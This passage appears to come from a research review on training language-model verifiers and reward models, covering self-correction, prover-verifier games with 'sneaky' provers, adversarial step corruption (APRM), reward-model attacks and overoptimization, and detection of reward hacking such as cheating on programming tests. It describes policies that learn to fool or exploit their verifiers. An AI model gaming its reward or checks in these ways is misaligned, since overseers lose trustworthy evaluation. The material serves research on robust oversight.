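Wu and colleagues conclude that a model learns to correct planted errors but not the context-dependent errors it tends to make. They sometimes describe this as a mismatch between the planted errors and the model's natural types of error, which is hard to reconcile with their own coverage analysis. They also suggest that the model may learn to check a step without learning to use the result to change its calculation. That could explain why it detects errors it can't correct, but not why it corrects nearly all the planted ones.

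The location of the errors is a likelier explanation. The coverage analysis compared errors at the points where a model had gone wrong, whereas the training data had errors at random points. Most steps are easy, so the model can catch a planted error by comparing it with what it would have written itself. A natural error occurs at a step that a near-identical model got wrong, so the tested model will often reach the same wrong result, fail to notice the error, and repeat it if asked for a correction. If this explanation is right, the model misses natural errors because they are difficult for it in particular, not because they are unfamiliar.

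Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar gap in small models trained on artificial school mathematics. These models typically err by starting to calculate a quantity before its inputs are known. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. In cases where the model had already made this same mistake itself, the classifier detected it only about 60% of the time.

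A direct test would plant other wrong results at the steps where models naturally fail. If the model missed those too, the step would be the cause, but if it caught them, the cause would be the particular wrong result it had missed before.

Other proposed causes of failed self-correction fit this gap less well. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own reply, and adding the word "Wait" after it removed most of the difference. But in Wu and colleagues' test, planted and natural errors both appeared in the model's own reply. And when Tsui moved models' uncorrected natural errors to the user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

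Earlier mistakes in a conversation can cause more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by having models keep a running total and inserting errors into the record of their previous answers. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason before answering were less affected. This effect can't explain the gap either, because Wu and colleagues cut every solution off at its first error.

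The amount of training may matter more. Ye and colleagues planted errors and corrections in about half of the solution steps used to train a model from scratch, and accuracy on one set of hard problems rose from 78% to 94%. Adding such data later and adjusting only a small number of parameters brought no significant improvement. Retraining the whole model worked, but took as much data as the original training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned only briefly, so training on planted errors might have transferred better if it had lasted longer.

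### Training on a model's own mistakes

Natural errors occur where a model tends to go wrong, but they become outdated as training changes the model. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems twice, telling it before the second attempt that the first might contain an error. They paired its wrong answers with right ones and fine-tuned it on the pairs. As training went on, the model got better at correcting wrong answers from its original version, even on new problems, but worse at correcting the wrong answers it was now producing.

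The same thing happened with code. After fine-tuning on pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But on a different set of problems, its second attempts at its own programs were 1.8 points less accurate than its first attempts. That is a loss of only three of the 164 problems, but before fine-tuning, the model had gained five on its second attempts.

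Kumar and colleagues therefore developed SCoRe, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model practises on the mistakes it is currently making. Fresh mistakes weren't enough by themselves. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the best first answer it could and then leave it alone. SCoRe first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then trains both, adding a bonus of

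α(r₂ − r₁)

to the reward for the second attempt, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Repairing an answer earns the bonus, and spoiling a right one costs the same amount.

The table shows the results on mathematics, as percentages of all problems:

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
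|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A second attempt lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the accuracy of the model trained with SCoRe by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model still corrected just 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with about 10% before training. SCoRe improved correction more on code, where the share of problems corrected on the second attempt rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

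SCoRe changed the training method as well as the source of the mistakes, and the method also matters. When Kumar and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage with fine-tuning on the model's own successful corrections, the gain from a second attempt fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points. *First Try Matters* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on solutions by Qwen3-8B, varying the share of solutions with natural corrections from none to all. The trained models became no better at turning a wrong answer into a right one.

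In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that supervised fine-tuning mostly shapes the solution, which runs to hundreds of tokens, and has little effect on the single decision whether to revise it. A reward for the final answer credits both equally. This may explain why fine-tuning often fails to teach self-correction. It doesn't explain why the skill failed to transfer to Qwen2.5's own mistakes, because fine-tuning did teach Qwen2.5 to correct planted errors.

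### Checking another model's work

A separate verifier only has to notice an error, not repair it, and noticing held up better than repairing in Wu and colleagues' experiment. It also doesn't necessarily share the generator's weaknesses. If natural errors are hard to catch because the checker would make them too, the result should apply to a verifier that closely resembles the generator, and much less to one that doesn't.

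A model is still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' when it checks them in a new conversation. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for lenient verifiers and for errors that fooled all the models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the verifier's own. A model that would accept half of other models' comparable errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. When the models answered the questions again without seeing the first answer, they made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

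A verifier from a different family than the model it checks has partly different weaknesses, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that such verifiers help most. This difference may also explain why training on planted bugs could teach CriticGPT, a separate critic, to find natural ones. But models find many of the same steps hard, so planting errors at random places may still give a separate verifier too little practice on the steps where it needs practice most.

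In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) trained a separate verifier entirely on planted errors. They inserted one invalid step into a sound logical argument and recalculated the later steps so that they followed from the error. With 20,000 training examples, the verifier's average F1 score for finding natural errors in mathematics rose from 4.1 to 19.2. The training transferred to some extent, but the score is still low. This may not be mainly because the errors were planted, since the subject also changed from logic to mathematics.

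## Training a verifier against a generator that tries to fool it

Errors planted at random places may rarely be the kind a verifier misses. Training rewards an adversarial generator only for errors that this particular verifier misses, so the generator learns to produce those errors.

In the invented example of weak and strong generators, the verifier trained on the weak generator's errors rejected only 20% of coherent reasoning from a false premise, so an adversarial generator would soon produce only that kind of error. If training on such reasoning raised its rejection rate to 50% and left the rates for other error types unchanged, the verifier would catch 60% of the strong generator's honest errors instead of 39%.

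But if the verifier also tended to accept some strange kind of text that no model writes when trying to answer correctly, the adversarial generator would find that weakness too, perhaps first. Fixing it wouldn't help the verifier catch mistakes in genuine attempts.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, had two language models play a game over grade-school mathematics problems. The prover is a generator whose prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it should write right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role wrong ones that do. The main aim was to get solutions that people can check easily, but the game also produces a verifier trained on adversarial errors. Each round has three stages:

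1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to the same problems. In round 0 they all come from the original prover. Later, provers from earlier rounds supply some of them, with as many right solutions as wrong ones from each.
2. The prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, while a program checks its final answers against the key.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models go back to their original weights.

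In the second stage, let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the problem in the same role. The reward is

- s, if s is positive and the solution fits the role;
- −s, if s is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role;
- −1, if s is zero or negative.

A sneaky prover therefore gains from a convincing wrong solution and loses from a convincing right one.

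Verifiers from different rounds start from the same weights and get the same amount of training, so they differ only in the solutions they learned from. In every round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones, but it needed more training steps than in the round before.

The helpful and sneaky roles share one set of weights, so the helpful role might have limited the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers that were only ever sneaky, using three different reward rules, to attack the verifiers from five rounds. These provers also needed more steps to fool later verifiers. When the verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack on those from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps, though a longer attack might have. When they had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept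 succeeding until round 4.

Larger verifiers were harder to exploit, but the game worked only within a range of verifier sizes relative to the prover. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute improved from round to round. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover so similar to it can easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues add that poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures at both extremes.

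The reward rule also affected how easily a verifier could use the authorship shortcut. Under an alternative rule that put fitting the role ahead of being convincing, the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. Under the original rule, the classifier did little better than chance by the last round. The number of steps to an exploit did not rise consistently under the alternative rule.

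### Smaller and better hidden flaws

In early rounds, the sneaky prover's solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later solutions had fewer. One late solution is for a problem in which two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The prover adds up the areas correctly, then gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps follow correctly from that wrong number.

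To measure the change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small parts of each solution. The lowest rating in a solution stayed very low across the rounds while the average rose, so the flaws remained but took up less of the text. In a pilot, ten contractors also judged the later sneaky solutions less accurately. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have improved their judgements, but fatigue could have caused the decline.

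One test used errors that weren't meant to deceive. The verifier had to pick the best solution from a set written by the helpful prover, half of them right and half wrong, and its choices improved over the rounds. However, each round's verifier was tested on solutions from that round's helpful prover, which had lost reward for writing convincing wrong solutions. The prover's errors may have become easier to spot, so the improvement doesn't prove that the verifier got better at catching unintentional mistakes.

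### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Training the helpful prover to be clear made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only to get the answer right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by dividing the work. They train a solver only to reach the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator receives the right answer and has to argue for a different one.

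With Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and a smaller Qwen2 model as verifier, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the prover in that version could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

The sneaky translator again needed more steps in the second round than in the first, but the experiment stopped there and included no human readers. The verifier also receives the solver's honest mistakes, because the translator has to keep wrong answers as well as right ones. But the translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing, so these mistakes may be easier to spot in its version than in the solver's own words. Kim and Lee don't report separate detection rates for honest and sneaky errors.

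### Corrupting one correct step

APRM, the method in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (November 2025), works on single steps. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it. It scores +1 for an error the verifier misses, 0 for one the verifier catches and −1 for a step that is still correct. If a share w of its steps are wrong and the verifier accepts a share f of those, its average score is

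wf − (1 − w).

The generator and verifier are both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and they take turns training. A generator that always writes a wrong step earns a reward of f, the verifier's false positive rate, which is the fraction of the generator's errors that the verifier accepts as correct. Half of the solution steps used to train the verifier come from reference solutions, and the other half are errors written by the current generator and earlier versions of it. Training on the older errors is meant to keep the verifier able to catch them.

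The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. One problem was to find the chance of rolling a 2 with a die whose faces change after the first roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found the chance of a 2 after an odd first roll (2/6) and after an even one (1/6), but then gave their plain average, 1/4, as the answer. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

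All the correct steps come from reference solutions and all the wrong ones from the generator, so the verifier could again learn to judge a step by its source rather than its correctness. Training against the generator discourages this shortcut, because a generator that copied the style of the references could get its errors past a verifier that relied on style.

A weaker point is the rule that decides whether a step is wrong, which uses no language model. It first requires the new step to be similar to the reference step in length and wording, then compares their formulas, numbers and units and looks for illegal operations. A correct step that uses a different method may fail this comparison. Training rewards the generator for producing such steps, because it scores a point whenever the rule marks a step wrong and the verifier accepts it, and a good verifier accepts correct steps. The verifier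 would then learn to reject sound reasoning. The paper reports no check of the rule against human labels. Two of its three examples of generated errors also share almost no wording with the reference step, although the rule as described allows at most 35% of the text to change.

### APRM's results, recomputed

The main test measures how many problems a solver gets right when the verifier guides its choice of steps. Several printed averages don't match the scores in their rows, so the averages below are recalculated from those scores, which cover five sets of mathematics problems. ReST-MCTS, the strongest trained alternative, gets its step labels from a search over possible solutions.

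| Solver | ReST-MCTS | "Hard Neg." | APRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0 | not tested | 52.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3 | not tested | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9 | 76.2 | 81.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |

APRM's average lead over ReST-MCTS is 2.3 points, rather than the paper's stated 3.4. The largest correction is for Gemma-3-27B, where the printed averages of 85.2 for APRM and 72.6 for ReST-MCTS give a lead of 12.6 points. The corrected lead is 1.9 points.

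This correction also removes the evidence for one of the paper's arguments, that verifiers trained on fixed data lose their value as solvers get stronger. ReST-MCTS was 7.6 points behind a search guided by Gemma-3-27B's own judgement in the printed averages, but it is 2.2 points ahead when the averages are recalculated from the table's rows.

APRM's lead came from problems unlike its training data. It was ahead by an average of 5.2 points on OlympiadBench and 3.1 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, it was 0.9 points behind.

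APRM scored 5.6 points higher than "Hard Neg." with Gemma-3-27B and 3.3 points higher with GPT-OSS-120B. This comparison could be the most informative, because the baseline's name suggests training on difficult wrong steps without a generator that adapts. But the paper doesn't describe how the baseline worked, so its results don't show that training against an adapting generator caused the lead.

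Solver accuracy, like best-of-N accuracy, measures error detection only indirectly, and a solver may recover from a bad step that the verifier missed. Still, the solvers' mistakes were natural, and the largest solver was far bigger than the generator APRM trained against. APRM's 2.6-point lead with that solver suggests that training against the generator helped to some extent with natural mistakes from a larger model.

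The only direct test on natural errors uses part of PRM800K and its human labels. APRM had the best accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of the verifiers compared, but the paper reports these results only in a bar chart.

APRM also missed errors that its generator rarely produced. The verifier tended to accept steps where a solver applied a theorem without checking that its conditions held. The paper suggests that the generator was too small to produce such errors. Using a 13-billion-parameter generator helped more than using a verifier of that size, but the larger model came from the older Llama 2 family, so size may not have been the reason.

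### Attacking reward models without an answer key

Both methods need a key or a reference solution to establish that an answer is wrong. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, wanted to harden reward models for open-ended answers, which have neither. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a stand-in. It trains a policy to maximise

R₁ − λR₂,

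where R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is between 8 and 12. The policy gets this reward only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the question. A high total means that the first model likes an answer the second one strongly dislikes. If both models wrongly like an answer, the method misses it.

People who compared the resulting answers with ordinary ones agreed that the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on which of three leading reward models it targeted. Most of the exploits had flaws that a reader would notice at once. Attacks transferred weakly between one of the models and the other two, and not at all between those two, so they exposed quirks of individual verifiers more than errors that are hard for all of them to catch.

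Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of these answers with better-than-average ordinary ones, added the pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

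Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the examples were not very diverse. The source of the answers may also have contributed, since every rejected answer in these pairs came from the adversarial policy and every preferred one came from an ordinary policy.

Training without an adversary can provide some of the same benefit. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RRM*, add training pairs in which one answer belongs to a different question, so that a reward model can't rely on length or format alone. RRM performed well in Bukharin and colleagues' tests, though policy training remained more stable with Adv-RM. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to steer a generator towards answers that the reward model itself scores wrongly, without specifying in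 advance what kind of failure to look for.

### Protection against other attacks

A hardened verifier is of limited use if it resists only the attack it trained on. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model against several kinds of attack and tested each version against all of them. In the first three attacks, a program edits a bad answer up to 512 times, trying to make it outscore a good one. In the last, it inserts an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives success rates, so lower is better, except in the last column:

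| Trained against | Typing and word-order edits | Word swaps chosen using the model's internals | Natural-sounding word swaps | Inserted sentences | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| Typing and word-order edits | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% | 63.0% |
| Word swaps using internals | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
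| All three and a fourth method | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training against either kind of edit helped somewhat against the other but did little against inserted sentences. In models that rank search results, training against typing edits made inserted sentences slightly more successful. No version had trained on natural-sounding word swaps, and that attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time, though it needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49 against the version with combined training.

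Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar limits with a different defence in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector, the Auditor, on the reward model's internal activity, while a policy called the Hacker tries to earn high scores without being detected. During later training, the Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers.

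An Auditor trained on answers that flatter the user could also recognise padded answers, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating on programming tests gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, while an Auditor trained on cheating detected it with an AUC of 0.84.

### Honest mistakes or exploits

Adversarial training has so far done more to make verifiers hard to exploit than to help them catch ordinary mistakes. On RewardBench, a standard test with ordinary answers, Adv-RM raised accuracy only from 83.3% to 84.0%, though it kept policy training stable for much longer. Tamber and colleagues saw no gain in ordinary accuracy from their combined training. But when they trained policies with an 8-billion-parameter reward model hardened in the same way, a judge preferred the results to those from an unhardened model, by 46% to 43% in one setting and 46%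 to 40% in another.

A measurement by Bukharin and colleagues helps explain this. On ordinary answers, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On the adversarial policy's answers, greater disagreement went with lower quality (−0.70). Searching for disagreement therefore finds bad answers mainly among the kinds of answers that ordinary generators don't produce.

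Beigi and colleagues also retrained a reward model on the Hacker's answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, cheating on programming tests fell from 57% to 32%, but the share of problems the policy solved on hidden tests hardly changed, from 37.1% to 36.8%.

APRM is the best evidence that training against an adversarial generator helps a verifier catch mistakes that weren't meant to fool it, but it too helped more when a model was being trained to raise the verifier's score. APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS was 1.8 points when the verifiers only guided Gemma-3-12B's choice of steps, and 4.4 points when their scores served as rewards for training the same model.

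How much a verifier learns about accidental mistakes from an adversarial generator probably depends on what the generator is allowed to write. APRM's generator has to stay close to a correct step, and OpenAI's sneaky prover was instructed to be coherent and penalized for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Their errors came to resemble those a capable model might make by accident. Adv-RM's reward has no such limit, and its policy produced crude text instead. CriticGPT learned to find natural bugs from ones inserted by hand, which were also small changes to otherwise plausible answers.

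None of these groups ran a direct test, which would mean training one verifier on adversarial errors and an identical one on the same number of natural errors, then counting how many of a stronger generator's natural errors each rejects.

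## Keeping a verifier up to date during reinforcement learning

An ordinary policy, rewarded only for scoring well, can learn the same errors as an adversarial generator, which is rewarded for fooling the verifier. This is because training reinforces every answer the verifier accepts, including the wrong ones. Developers can respond by retraining the verifier on the policy's latest answers. How well this works depends largely on where the labels for those answers come from.

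### Why accepted errors multiply

The hypothetical verifier trained on a weak generator's errors accepts 10% of arithmetic slips, 20% of self-contradictions and 80% of errors that follow coherently from a false premise. Suppose it also accepts 90% of right answers, and half of the policy's answers are right at the start. In each round of training, the policy learns to produce each type of answer in proportion to how often the verifier accepted it.

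| | Right answers | Share of errors from a false premise | Error-detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 0.80 |
| After one round | 82% | 40% | 0.59 |
| After two rounds | 91% | 78% | 0.34 |

The unchanged verifier catches a smaller share of errors because those that remain are mostly the kind it misses. The policy has still become much more accurate, so a falling error-detection rate doesn't by itself mean that training has gone wrong.

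Wrong answers are more dangerous when the verifier accepts them more readily than right ones. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of an odd kind that the verifier always accepts. Right answers are 500 times as common at first, but that ratio falls by 10% each round. The odd kind stays rare for dozens of rounds, becomes as common as right answers after 59, and then takes over. The average score rises throughout, while the share of right answers first rises and then falls.

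### Fixed labels and fresh ones

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared a fixed reward model with one they kept retraining. People chose the best of four texts written by a version of GPT-2. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train the policy. In the offline version, all the labelled texts came from the original model. In the online version, the team kept collecting labels on the current policy's texts and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Each retraining started from the original language model and used all the labels collected so far.

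People preferred the Reddit post summaries written by the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time over those written by the offline policy, which were often inaccurate. Fresh labels made almost no difference when the task was to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have needed very little data.

Fresh labels also had a limit, because they could repeat the labellers' own biases. The summarizing policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The team suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, asking the same labellers about newer summaries would only have reinforced the copying.

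*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how far a policy can safely be optimised against a fixed reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements this required, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, replaced the human labellers. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers for a small model's score while tracking the gold score. The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

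The curves were regular enough to describe with formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original model. With best-of-N ranking, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

which peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning it followed

gold score = d(α − β log d),

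which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more labels both led to better gold scores.

Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scorers would partly mean picking lucky ones. But the gold score would still go up, by a fraction

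Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

of any rise in the small model's score. A decline requires some other kind of error, such as a type of answer that the small model consistently overrates.

A stronger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance from the original model, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, although the larger policy started better and gained less. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original model, as Ziegler and colleagues had done, worked like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

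The approach has also worked with newer and larger models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its own scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

Agents show the same pattern. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a policy on scores from a fixed verifier, which had learned from 10,000 attempts. The scores kept rising, while the share of tasks the agent completed peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the policy may have moved too far from the attempts the verifier trained on, or that there may have been too few of those attempts. The first problem calls for new attempts by the updated policy, while more attempts by the original policy might fix the second.

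Some of what a policy learns from a fixed verifier is writing style. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy was trained on a process reward model's scores. Rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43% of the gain in score.

### Updating against an answer key

Gupta and Joshi also report that a fixed process reward model loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds. The finding comes from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method called PRIME to prevent it. Labelling individual steps during training would cost too much, so PRIME uses the kind of verifier that Yuan and colleagues had developed earlier, which derives step scores from labels on whole answers. It repeats four steps throughout training:

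1. The policy writes several answers to each question.
2. A program checks the final answers against the key.
3. The verifier trains on these fresh labels and scores every token of the answers.
4. The policy trains on a combination of the token scores and the final-answer results.

Compared with training that rewards only the final answer, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples and improved performance on difficult mathematics by 6.9%. Cui and colleagues say that continually updating the verifier was the key to this success.

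The labels in PRIME are independent of the verifier, so they can correct it when it is wrong, but they cover only the final answer, not the reasoning. This kind of verifier may also need updating more than others do. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), its scores may depend more on superficial features of the wording, which would help explain why such scores have transferred poorly to other models' answers.

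### A proof verifier that keeps learning

A proof has no final answer to check, so someone has to judge the argument itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with human experts as graders and gradually shifted the grading to the verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had an existing DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise its attempts. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

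The verifier writes an analysis that lists any flaws and ends with a score. In reinforcement learning, it earned

1 − |its score − the experts' score|.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a low score receives the full reward even if the flaws it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis raised the average rating from 0.85 to 0.96 and left the accuracy of the proof scores unchanged.

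The verifier then supplied rewards for the generator, which had to write a proof and an analysis of that proof. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the analysis for 24%. A generator that presents a worthless proof as perfect gets 0, while one that correctly explains what is wrong with it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate analysis gets 1. The generator therefore does best if it finds and fixes its mistakes before finishing.

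As the generator improved, it wrote flawed proofs that the verifier could miss in a single attempt. These are useful training examples, but only with the right labels, and the flaws had become harder for people to find as well. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They then noticed that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and automated the whole procedure:

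1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes m separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets a 1.
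5. Any other proof is dropped or goes to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced the human labellers. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but the main text gives no numbers for that agreement.

### What repeated checking can and can't add

An invented example shows how a verifier can produce labels better than its own single verdicts. Let n be 32, m be 5 and k be 2. Suppose a flaw is so subtle that one analysis finds it only 10% of the time, but the checks always confirm it once someone has pointed it out. The chance that at least two analyses find it is

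1 − 0.9³² − 32 × 0.1 × 0.9³¹ = 0.84.

The procedure correctly labels 84% of such proofs as flawed, sets 12% aside and wrongly passes 3%. A single analysis would have passed 90%.

The checks matter just as much for sound proofs. Suppose an analysis reports a nonexistent flaw in a sound proof 10% of the time. Without checks, the procedure would label 84% of sound proofs as flawed. If one check wrongly confirms a nonexistent flaw 20% of the time, a majority of five checks does so only 6% of the time, and the share of sound proofs labeled as flawed drops to 1.5%.

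This assumes that the verifier sometimes notices the flaw. If it notices a certain kind of flaw only once in a thousand analyses, all 32 analyses will miss it in 97% of the proofs that contain it. Those proofs then enter the training data labeled as perfect, and the next verifier learns to accept them. Repeated checking can therefore make an unreliable skill reliable, but it can make a true blind spot worse. Analyses by one model also tend to miss the same things, so 32 of them catch fewer flaws than 32 independent ones would.

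### How well the proof system did

For the hardest problems, the final model kept a pool of 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and used the reported flaws to write better versions, for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the best proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also fully solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and part of a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

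The solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and for the unsolved ones the model had usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier remained useful against a much stronger generator than the one it started with. The paper also reports that DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-competition problems, but this is weaker evidence because the final verifier did the marking and the generator had been trained to score well with it.

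The main text has no comparison with a frozen verifier, so the results don't show how much of the system's performance came from retraining on new proofs rather than from a capable base model, the experts' original scores and the large amount of computing used on each problem.

### When the verifier supplies its own labels

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tested a frozen verifier and one that learned only from its own verdicts. They used Scale-RAE, a model that creates and interprets images. After creating an image, the model judges whether it matches the prompt, and the reward is how strongly it answers "yes". Three outside models that predict which images people prefer provided a separate score, which was not used in this training.

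In all five training runs with the judge frozen, the model's own score rose while the outside score fell. Accuracy on GenEval, a separate test of whether images match their prompts, dropped by 7.6 points. The images were still varied and looked normal, but details were wrong. For example, a white truck became a van, and a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer. The policy had learned to make plausible errors that the judge accepts, much like those a strong generator makes.

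When the judge shared its weights with the policy, training also damaged the judge. Its AUC on a fixed set of good and bad images fell from 0.81 to 0.63, and the loss on GenEval grew to 9.4 points. The frozen judge's AUC on the same set couldn't change, but its verdicts on new images became less reliable as the policy moved away from the original model, and their correlation with the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

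Chen and Pan then ran five rounds of 2,000 training steps each, retraining the judge between rounds on the policy's latest images, with the judge's own verdicts as labels. Agreement with the outside models recovered briefly after each retraining and then declined again, and its peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

The training data in this experiment was as up to date as possible, but the labels added little information to the verifier's own judgments. With the usual classification loss, each example moves the verifier's probability towards the label. A label equal to that probability therefore changes nothing, and one that rounds it to yes or no only makes the verifier more confident, including in its mistakes. DeepSeek's labels also came from the model itself, but each combined many attempts with checks by a model that had learned from experts, so they could contradict the verifier's first verdict.

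Chen and Pan updated the judge for the first 250 steps, then froze it while a copy kept updating. After that, the outside models scored one image in sixteen, mainly those that the copy scored much higher than the frozen judge did. This worked better on two benchmarks than having an outside judge score every image.

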